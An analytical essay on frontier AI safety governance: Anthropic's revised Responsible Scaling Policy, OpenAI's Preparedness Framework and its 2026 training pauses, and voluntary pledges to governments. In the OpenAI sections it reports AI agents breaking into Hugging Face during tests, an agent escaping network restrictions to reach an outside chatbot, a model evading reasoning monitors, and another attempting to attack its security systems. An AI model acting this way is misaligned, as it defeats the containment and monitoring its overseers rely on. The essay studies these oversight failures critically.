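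Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had opened with a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) divides that commitment between two columns of a table. One column lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and the other lists recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit" to following alone.

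The table's last row, on models that can automate the work of large research teams, shows how much this changed. In the industry column, Anthropic calls for a strong argument that even a state-backed team could not steal such a model and that no insider, including the chief executive, could misuse it. In its own column, it promises research projects on security, full records of its AI development, tests of how its models behave and regular reports. It does not promise to stop if these are inadequate. The policy still has a threshold and describes the safeguards that should follow, but the company no longer has to wait for them before proceeding.

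Anthropic's reason was that the overall risk depends on every developer. If careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development and the others lose their chance to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen".

#### Risk reports and outside reviewers

Anthropic has replaced the old commitment with a risk report published every three to six months. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current text, requires the report to cover all of the company's public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. In the report, Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. The company must also admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models add just as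 much risk.

Anthropic published its first risk report in February 2026 and its second in August. The August *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case about misaligned models in eight numbered claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. This is close to a safety case, although the policy lets Anthropic report a high risk and carry on. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which is interesting but hardly independent.

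The rules for outside reviewers are fairly strict. A reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people involved may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there. Reviewers see nearly everything, have 30 days to comment and may publish their disagreements, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

However, Anthropic has to hold such a review on its own initiative only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and has redactions that would stop an outside expert from judging the risk. A model counts as highly capable once Anthropic concludes it has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. In its roadmap of safety goals, Anthropic considers that plausible as soon as early 2027. A reviewer cannot block a model and may finish after the company has made its decision.

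Outside review so far has therefore been mostly voluntary. In October 2025 METR reviewed a trial version of the sabotage report, which covered Claude Opus 4. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but criticised some of the reasoning. More recently Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access like an employee's. They could see much more than someone who only reads a finished report, but the policy does not yet require them.

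#### The appendix on competitors

An appendix keeps a limited commitment to delay. It covers two situations:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- **Every competitor with such a model is careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that they can all make that argument. It will delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good.

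If a competitor finds a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

The appendix does not cover the most likely case, in which a less careful competitor is close behind. It also depends on evidence about other companies' secret work, which Anthropic concedes it will often lack. So the commitment to delay applies mainly where Anthropic would lose little by delaying.

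### Goals that Anthropic grades itself

The roadmap replaces the earlier threat of a pause with the risk of public embarrassment if Anthropic misses its goals. It lists dated goals, which version 3.0 describes as "not hard commitments", and Anthropic reports publicly on whether it has met them. Anthropic aims not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot achieve it.

The clearest success was in finding jailbreaks. Anthropic wanted to have, by January 2027, an internal method at least as good at this as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. By October 2026 it had compared an automated system with the best human submissions on eight questions for each of three generations of its classifiers. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other, and it took a day or two instead of weeks or months.

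Anthropic's *Previous goals* records that the company relaxed other goals. Ten days before the May deadline for the first phase of a project on extreme security, Anthropic postponed the deadline to the end of September so that staff could work on more ordinary security improvements. It then reported that it had "broadly achieved" the goal, although it had not focused on the physical security controls.

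Another goal, due on 1 October, was to check that Anthropic trains Claude in line with its published constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. Anthropic ran the check on a sample of training data, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed and stopped running it routinely. It had also tested its arguments about Claude's behaviour less extensively than it intended. It retired the goal on 19 October and is considering which goals would work best.

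None of this looks scandalous, and ordinary companies rarely explain their missed deadlines in such detail. Each entry gives the old goal, the new one, the date and the reason, in a format armies would recognise. Unlike Anthropic, however, a subordinate commander who wants more time has to ask someone with the authority to refuse.

### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic amended the new policy four times in its first five months.

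| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Redefined the threshold for automated research, and stated that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Let the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and entitled it to regular briefings |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and revised the rules for updates between risk reports |
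| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Redefined the threshold for automated research again, changed who sees unredacted reports, and required Anthropic to disclose each redaction |

Some of these changes made the policy stricter. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, gained powers over outside review. Others loosened it. All staff with regular clearance used to see the complete risk reports, but now Anthropic need only show them to 200 people. A report may also describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication, and the August report used the full 30 days.

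The new weapons threshold is harder to classify, because it covers less destructive weapons but probably requires a larger contribution from the model. Under version 3.0, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help a team with moderate resources and expert support to cause a catastrophe far worse than COVID-19. Since version 3.3, a model meets it if it can replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit, and the weapon need only be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19.

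The threshold for automated research matters most, because it determines when outside review can become compulsory and when the appendix applies. In version 3.0, a model reached the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced this test with two alternatives. The threshold was now reached if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress had doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation.

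Doubling the speed of progress is a demanding standard. One year must produce two years' worth of progress, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold (9 × 9).

Version 3.1 compared the actual speed of AI progress with the speed Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Version 3.4 also compares it with the fastest sustained progress seen before AI gave such help. Suppose that earlier maximum was *r*, and a chip shortage would now cut the speed to *r*/2, but help from AI keeps it at *r*. Version 3.1 could have counted this as a doubling, because progress is twice as fast as it would be without that help. Version 3.4 does not, because the speed would have to reach 2*r*.

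Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady trend may continue. This is a reasonable definition of that particular danger. But according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, Claude was already writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May. Under the amendment, AI could do a very large share of the research without triggering the second alternative, as long as the overall pace does not double. The first alternative would still apply if the models could replace the whole research staff.

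Anthropic updated the policy's web page on 2 December 2026, with version 3.4 still in force.

### Who can change the policy and who checks it

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose amendments. The board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish each new version, with a record of the changes, no later than the day it takes effect. Nobody outside the company has to agree to the changes.

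The policy has no formal procedure for exceptions. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application" and decides with the chief executive whether a risk assessment is good enough to proceed. They need permission only if their case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models create much of the risk anyway. The board and the Trust must then both approve the risk report. This requirement is the closest thing in the policy to a retained rule, and it covers the argument that a company in a race would find most tempting.

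The rules for internal use are looser. Under the goal that Anthropic retired in October, the Responsible Scaling Officer could let staff use a new model temporarily before the audit of its behaviour was complete, and Anthropic expected he usually would. Anthropic was then supposed to examine the decision in its risk reports. Unlike practical drift, this shortcut was written down, so an inspector would at least know to look for it.

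Employees can report a suspected breach anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not work for him. A complaint about the officer can go to a board member. Anthropic must investigate promptly, keep a record, protect the employee from retaliation and update the board every quarter. In March 2026 it published an expanded procedure that also lets staff ask informally whether something would be a violation.

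If a report proves correct and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board but only "may" tell the public. The policy names no penalties beyond "appropriate and proportional corrective action". About once a year an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, such as publishing risk reports on time, but not whether its decisions were safe or the risks acceptable.

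### The argument over hard commitments

Karnofsky led the drafting of version 3.0, so he is defending his own work. He is open about this, and some of his evidence is unflattering to Anthropic.

Karnofsky's first argument is that the old commitments would have required the impossible. At the next safety levels, Anthropic would have had to protect its model weights from state-backed attackers. Its leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching the relevant thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to have the protection ready by then without pausing, potentially for years. A goal so far out of reach also didn't motivate anyone. Work on ASL-3 had been urgent and focused, but for ASL-4 the choice seemed to be between long shots and routine improvements.

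He also argues that a pause by Anthropic alone would achieve little. Some competitors are not far behind and would treat it as an opportunity. It would also not alarm governments, because there may be a long period in which a company can't show that its models are safe and nobody can show that they are dangerous. The experience with ASL-3 supports him on that last point.

The third and most troubling argument concerns pressure on staff, who knew that declaring a model over one of the higher thresholds would require a pause that could badly damage the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions. Version 3.0 removes this pressure by dropping the required pause. Anthropic could also have kept the requirement and let someone else decide whether a model had crossed a threshold,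 much as the Army brought in generals from outside the command to investigate the Kunduz hospital attack.

The argument about competitors is strong but less decisive than it looks. Armies often restrict themselves when their enemies do not, as McChrystal's forces did in Afghanistan. But that restraint was meant to help them win, while an AI company that pauses for years could permanently lose its influence. Karnofsky is probably right that an unconditional promise by one company is a poor way to make the world safer. It follows that the rule should apply to all developers, and Anthropic agrees, since its policy recommends that third parties decide whose safety arguments are adequate.

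Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that people easily got the impression of a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

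A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, had already called the presentation misleading, because the policy did not strictly require a pause and its author did not expect one. But GovAI, whose first reaction to version 3.0 was negative, describes the original simply as a commitment to pause. If specialists in AI governance read it that way, employees and legislators could reasonably do the same. GovAI adds that frameworks like this one became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. That supports Karnofsky's argument that a policy can be useful without being unbreakable, but it also means more people were relying on the text.

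The four shortfalls of 2024 were breaches, because Anthropic failed to follow rules that were in force. Version 3.0, by contrast, was a lawful change, made under the policy's own procedure and published with reasons. It removed the commitment to pause before that commitment became hard to keep. Nothing in the public record shows that Anthropic trained or released a model in violation of the commitment.

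The rule had some binding force, contrary to the claim that it never bound anyone, because it helped produce the classifiers, which cost money and annoyed customers. But Anthropic dropped it when faced with the prospect of a long pause. Rules of engagement are mainly meant to constrain people when obeying is hard, and a rule that is dropped at that point cannot do this.

Anthropic could have kept more of the old policy. METR's 2023 proposal allowed a developer to continue if competitors made the risk unacceptable anyway, but only if the developer told its staff, its board and the authorities that it was using the exception and that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic needed such a clause, and concedes that this would not obviously have been wrong. He decided against it partly because staff would have had two incompatible plans, and partly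 because he doubted that an announcement would alarm anyone. He may be right about the public reaction, but a company is easier to hold to account when it must announce an exception than when it has deleted the commitment.

On 30 November 2026, nine months after version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic delayed its latest model by six weeks, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could be longer if he was not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco 2026) describes the delay as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

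This is some evidence for Karnofsky's view that a company can act cautiously without binding itself. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents the company's recent steps as voluntary and still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. He would end the delay once he himself is satisfied, and the policy gives nobody outside Anthropic the power to extend it.

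## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the training pauses of 2026

In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, OpenAI still had a similar rule. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires it to halt development of a model if the model becomes dangerous enough and the company has not yet worked out suitable safeguards. In August, OpenAI concluded that a model called Astra might have become that dangerous. The company paused some of its training that summer and again in September, but the halt rule played a smaller part in both pauses than one might expect.

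### High and Critical models

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tests its models for three kinds of dangerous ability and sets two capability thresholds for each. A model at the High threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, while a model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger.

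| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the work of creating a threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or finds and exploits important software flaws automatically | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
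| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

Once a model reaches High in any category, OpenAI must have strong security controls. In biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have protection against misuse before releasing the model. In cybersecurity, it must also have protection against a misaligned model (one that acts against its developer's intentions) before staff use the model on a large scale.

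A Critical model needs sufficient safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

This is a fairly loose if-then commitment. The framework gives examples of safeguards only for the High level, so in 2025 OpenAI had not published a Critical standard. It could end a halt by writing one and then judging that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the framework doesn't specify how confident OpenAI has to be. For this reason, an early critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment".

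### Who decides

Before a release, staff report the model's test results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, assesses the planned safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. He also appoints the group's members to one-year terms. The framework lets him decide without the group, so the group cannot "filibuster" a decision.

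The board can reverse the chief executive's decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports. This check works only if the directors step in. Under a retained rule, the superior would have to agree first.

The group also recommends amendments to the framework, and the chief executive decides whether to adopt them. Any employee can report a suspected violation. OpenAI promises corrective action if the report proves correct, in the same vague wording as Anthropic.

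The framework also has a clause about rivals. If another developer creates or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It first has to confirm the facts rigorously and then meet three conditions:

- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges it.
- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to prove this.

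The second condition resembles METR's 2023 proposal that developers be required to declare when they are using an exception. The third is easy to meet if the rival has hardly any safeguards.

OpenAI did not cite this clause when it released Astra. But even when OpenAI does not invoke the clause, its advisory group considers the risk that other companies' models already create when judging whether safeguards are sufficient. A careless rival could therefore lower the standard without OpenAI announcing anything.

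### From the 2023 version to 2026

OpenAI (2023) published the first version as a "beta" in December 2023. Under this version, OpenAI scored each model's risk from low to critical after adding safeguards. It could release only models that scored medium or below, and continue developing only those that scored high or below.

The 2025 version dropped the low and medium levels. OpenAI had come to think it was a mistake to measure safeguards by repeating the capability tests on the protected model, so it decided to test each safeguard separately. The new version also removed persuasion from the tracked risks and moved nuclear risks to a list for further research.

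In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with rules in California and the EU. OpenAI wrote that the older framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The two texts overlap, but OpenAI warns in the new one that they may define catastrophic risk differently. The Marines in Beirut also had two sets of rules, but they had less time than OpenAI's staff to check which one applied.

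Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that by August OpenAI was rewriting the older framework because its models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. OpenAI's *Safety* page listed no new version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. During both pauses, then, the company was working from a framework it already considered out of date.

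### The August pause

One of the two events that led to the first pause was the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during security tests with reduced safeguards. OpenAI began responding in early July, and then stopped its most capable models from running in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Staff then decided case by case what could restart.

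The other event was a set of test results for Astra, which had no part in the break-in. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider pause. For two weeks the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was also moving resources to safety work.

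The announcement did not name anyone who ordered the pause. The chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, briefed reporters, but the framework gave the final decision to the chief executive or his delegate.

No written rule clearly required the whole pause. The framework does not provide for a pause after a security incident. If there is reasonable evidence that safeguards are not working as expected, OpenAI has to check the evidence and review the safeguards, but it can keep training meanwhile. The framework gives more support for the limits on Astra, because it requires extra safeguards during development for models that OpenAI expects to reach Critical. OpenAI wrote that it "wanted to take the time necessary" to meet its standards, and did not cite the halt rule as its reason for stopping the other training.

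The halt rule probably did not require OpenAI to stop all work on Astra on 7 August, because its wording appears to apply only once a model reaches Critical, and OpenAI had not yet given Astra that rating. A strict reader could still argue that work should have stopped, since OpenAI had not finished working out its safeguards. Tying the duty to halt to the rating also makes the rule easier to avoid, because a company that controls when it issues the rating can delay the duty.

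OpenAI had already stopped training when it worked out many of the conditions for restarting. It required stronger isolation, so that no single failure would let a model reach the internet. It extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous leading model. For the largest run, it also wanted more evidence from smaller experiments that the models behaved as intended.

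OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, after putting the new requirements in place. Nobody outside the company had to agree that it had met them. The pause was still a sacrifice for OpenAI, which wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work.

### The first Critical model

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first. In tests led by experts, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

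OpenAI also tested Astra on 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra turned these flaws into working attacks much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. These results reflect the access OpenAI planned to give approved security defenders, not the public version.

OpenAI deserves credit for issuing the rating. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and the expert tests OpenAI described covered only a browser and an operating system, so a company looking for an excuse to withhold the rating could have asked for more evidence. But the rating had much milder consequences for OpenAI than it would have had under Anthropic's old policy, where Karnofsky feared a pause of years. OpenAI released Astra two days after announcing it.

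Before that release, the framework required OpenAI to have sufficient safeguards during development and to judge its safeguards for release sufficient. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It announced no finished update before it released Astra, and at the end of September it was still working on a framework for training. This was not strictly a breach, because OpenAI had stated an expectation rather than a promise, but the update would have been the obvious place to define the Critical standard.

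*Path to Astra* does describe what safeguards for such a model must achieve. They must robustly prevent attackers from using it against well-protected systems, and rapidly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own. OpenAI gave these results as evidence:

- **Misuse:** Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that tried to get round its restrictions on cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
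- **Unauthorised actions:** OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its normal safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests. Astra never did.

These are large improvements, but OpenAI did not publish a pass mark for either test. Without one, an outsider cannot tell whether 91.5% was comfortably enough, barely enough or the best OpenAI could do.

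The company also limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, at first to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that these limits would prevent some legitimate work to fix security flaws.

However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, and Astra was better at controlling what it wrote. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released the model anyway, because Astra was less likely to break safety restrictions and had other protections. That judgement may have been sound, but an outside reviewer with the power to refuse a release would be most useful for decisions of this kind.

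### The half-hour rule and the September pause

In August OpenAI had also published a rule for emergencies that is much closer to a military rule of engagement than anything in the framework. If the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule sets the trigger, the deadline and the people responsible in advance, and it makes pausing the default when those people are unsure.

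Less than five weeks later, on 20 September, an AI agent in training got past its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later. But the agent ran for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it, as Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026) also reported.

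OpenAI therefore seems to have missed its own deadline by about two hours, assuming the alert was serious enough for the half-hour rule to apply. The staff may not be entirely to blame, because TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch had failed. If the people on duty tried to stop the agent in time, they followed the rule but had no working way to carry it out.

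A drill might have exposed the problem. The 2025 framework had given safety drills a lower priority because OpenAI preferred to test its safeguards continuously. Testing whether a model can get past a safeguard is useful, but it does not show whether the people on duty can shut the model down.

The half-hour rule covered only the activity that set off the alert. OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, though the framework did not require it. Before restarting, it investigated the cause and added blocks to two independent layers of its network protection. 日本時事新聞 attributes the decision to pause to the company, not to any named person.

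OpenAI showed similar restraint that month when it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Together, these decisions are good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes make large sacrifices for safety without an explicit rule, but weaker evidence about what it would do if its leaders wanted to continue and a rule required it to stop.

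### The rules of November 2026

On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards from training to release. A model starts in research, moves to internal use by staff and may then be released to the public. Before each move, OpenAI reviews the model and its safeguards.

In research, the most capable models now train without a live connection to the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers for weaknesses. If the monitoring system detects that a model has reached the internet, it alerts security staff and stops the work automatically, so for this one trigger OpenAI no longer has to rely on someone making the right decision within half an hour.

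Internal use is riskier in some ways, because the model can reach the internet, the company's source code and its staff's Slack messages. OpenAI therefore tests beforehand whether the model behaves as intended and how easily staff can monitor it. Internal use of Astra had to wait for the test of behaviour.

In this respect OpenAI's practice has become stricter than its 2025 framework, which mentions protection against misaligned models mainly for large-scale internal use. Snook found drift in the opposite direction in northern Iraq. But a company can quietly relax a practice that isn't written down, whereas outsiders can at least compare the old and new versions of a published framework.

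OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the new halt system, which connects all the computing jobs in which models run for research. Once someone decides to intervene, the system stops the model's output within 35 seconds. It works at the level of the shared infrastructure, so it does not depend on researchers remembering to build a stop function into each program. In the terms of the six questions, silence from the system means stop, because model output also stops if the system itself breaks down.

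This should fix a delay like September's if a faulty switch caused it. It would help less if a person hesitated, because the 35 seconds start only after someone has made the decision. Staff also have to notice the problem first, and METR reported in October that an outside test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, as it stood in July, had found gaps.

If a safeguard fails, OpenAI investigates even if no one was harmed. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and if staff disagree about publishing it, the Safety Advisory Group decides. The group does not have the final say over releasing a model.

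OpenAI's plans for safety cases are less settled. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September during the second pause, argued that the company should require structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a full safety case of the kind that aviation and nuclear power use. OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and offered some early guidelines, with a framework to come later.

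In both pauses, OpenAI stopped training first and then worked out what it needed to do before restarting. Under a firm rule requiring a written safety case to continue, training would stop whenever the case was missing or no longer matched the facts, and staff would not have to persuade anyone to call a pause. The chief executive could still accept a weak case, unless the new framework gave that decision to someone he did not appoint.

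## Pledges to governments, from the 2023 White House commitments to the 2026 Joint Commitment

Anthropic and OpenAI can each rewrite their own frameworks without outside approval. A pledge to a government looks harder to drop, because someone outside the company knows the terms and may object. Since 2023, leading AI developers have made four prominent pledges of this kind, three at the invitation of governments and one at that of King Charles. None has a stated penalty, so holding developers to them depends largely on whether the wording is exact enough for an outsider to notice a breach.

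| Pledge | Companies | Most exact promise | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7, later 16 | Publish a report on each significant new model | Nobody named |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16, later 20 | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Nobody named |
| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, September 2026 | 6 | Hire an outside auditor (by 31 December 2026, a date added later) | An auditor that each company hires |
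| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | At least 5 | Build AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" | Nobody named |

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

The first seven companies were Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection, as Ee and O’Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, list them. Eight more, including Nvidia and IBM, joined in September 2023, and Apple followed in 2024. They made eight promises:

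- to have insiders and outsiders attack their models in search of dangers, known as red-teaming
- to share information about risks with each other and with governments
- to protect unreleased model weights from theft
- to encourage outsiders to report flaws
- to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
- to publish reports on what their models can and cannot safely do
- to give priority to research on risks to society
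- to build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges

An outsider can check whether a report exists, but would probably find it much harder to show that a company failed to give priority to research. Some of the promises called for outside oversight, but O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that the promises left open who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

The scope was also unclear. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limits its promises about particular models to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gives GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, the promises cover nearly every leading model since, but if the frontier moves as models improve, they don't cover a new model that is slightly weaker than its best rival. The text for the September group, the White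 House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), is looser still, because how a company handles each commitment depends on the capabilities of each system.

The companies intended the White House commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and there was no procedure for leaving early. In March 2025, after President Trump had replaced President Biden, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had removed the commitments from its website. Anthropic replied that it still stood by them. An army would have sent a message cancelling or confirming the old rules.

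The British and South Korean governments announced the more ambitious Seoul commitments at a summit in May 2024. The participating companies included Zhipu AI of China, Mistral of France and Samsung. Each promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Each also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

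This is an if-then commitment that looks strong, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has reached them. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause with one that depends on its competitors, which is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise. Anthropic could perhaps argue that it had only revised its view of which risks were intolerable, but nobody had the job of judging that argument.

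The Seoul promise with a deadline did better. Companies had until the next summit, in France in February 2025, to publish a safety framework. In March 2025, METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks, all of them among the 20 signatories, though xAI's was only a draft. The deadline probably hurried several companies into writing their first framework. It also let outsiders see which companies had missed it, though those companies suffered some bad publicity at most.

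### Google DeepMind's framework and the Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework a few days before the Seoul summit. The third version, from September 2025, sets capability thresholds in five areas:

- **Weapons:** the model significantly helps people to cause mass harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
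- **Cyberattacks:** the model gives attackers comparable help in causing severe damage.
- **Harmful manipulation:** someone could use the model to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale in high-stakes situations.
- **AI research:** the model greatly speeds up AI progress or automates the work of research teams.
- **Misalignment:** the model reasons well enough about its own situation to undermine human control. Google DeepMind describes its approach here as exploratory.

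OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked risks five months before Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own. The two companies presumably had much the same evidence, so thresholds seem to reflect their drafters' judgement as well as the state of the science.

Google DeepMind's staff run early-warning tests, which should raise an alert some time before a model reaches a threshold and lead to a response plan. If a model does reach a threshold for misuse, Google DeepMind will release it only after an internal governance body has accepted a safety case. The third version also calls for safety cases before large-scale internal use of models that reach the advanced thresholds for AI research. If a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company "aims" to tell the appropriate government authorities, whereas a military rule would require a commander to report the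 risk.

The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro arose under the second version, from February 2025. That version warned that Google's use of its protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The events were as follows:

- **25 March 2025:** Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model. Within days anyone can use it free of charge.
- **16 April:** Google publishes a six-page report on the model. Several experts complain to TechCrunch that it is thin and omits the Frontier Safety Framework.
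- **17 June:** Google declares the model generally available and publishes a longer technical report.
- **29 August:** Sixty British parliamentarians accuse Google of breaking its promises, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK.

The later reports disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off the early warning for cyberattacks, although Google judged that it had not reached the threshold. The public would have wanted this kind of information in March.

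Google first defended itself in April, when its head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the release was an experiment and that Google would publish a full report when the model became generally available. She added that Google had already tested the model for safety. In August a spokesperson told TIME that Google was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that outside testers had also checked Gemini 2.5.

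The parliamentarians wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, to set a timetable for its safety reports and to name the outside testers. These requests addressed gaps in the original promises, neither of which set a deadline. The Seoul text calls for public transparency, with exceptions for sensitive information, and the White House text calls for reports on significant public releases. On a literal reading, Google could publish three weeks or three months late without breaking either promise.

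The parliamentarians still had the better argument. A safety report is meant to help people decide whether and how to use a model, so it loses much of its value if it is published after they have started. An "experiment" open to everybody is a public release in the ordinary sense. OpenAI used a similar excuse that April when it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

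In the Sanremo format, the drafters would have had to fill in a deadline: "Publication of a safety report is required no later than (SPECIFY time) after any member of the public gains access." They could have done this in a few minutes at the summit if the companies had agreed to it. The protest may still have helped. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published a separate report that month on the model's tests under the framework.

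### Scoring the companies

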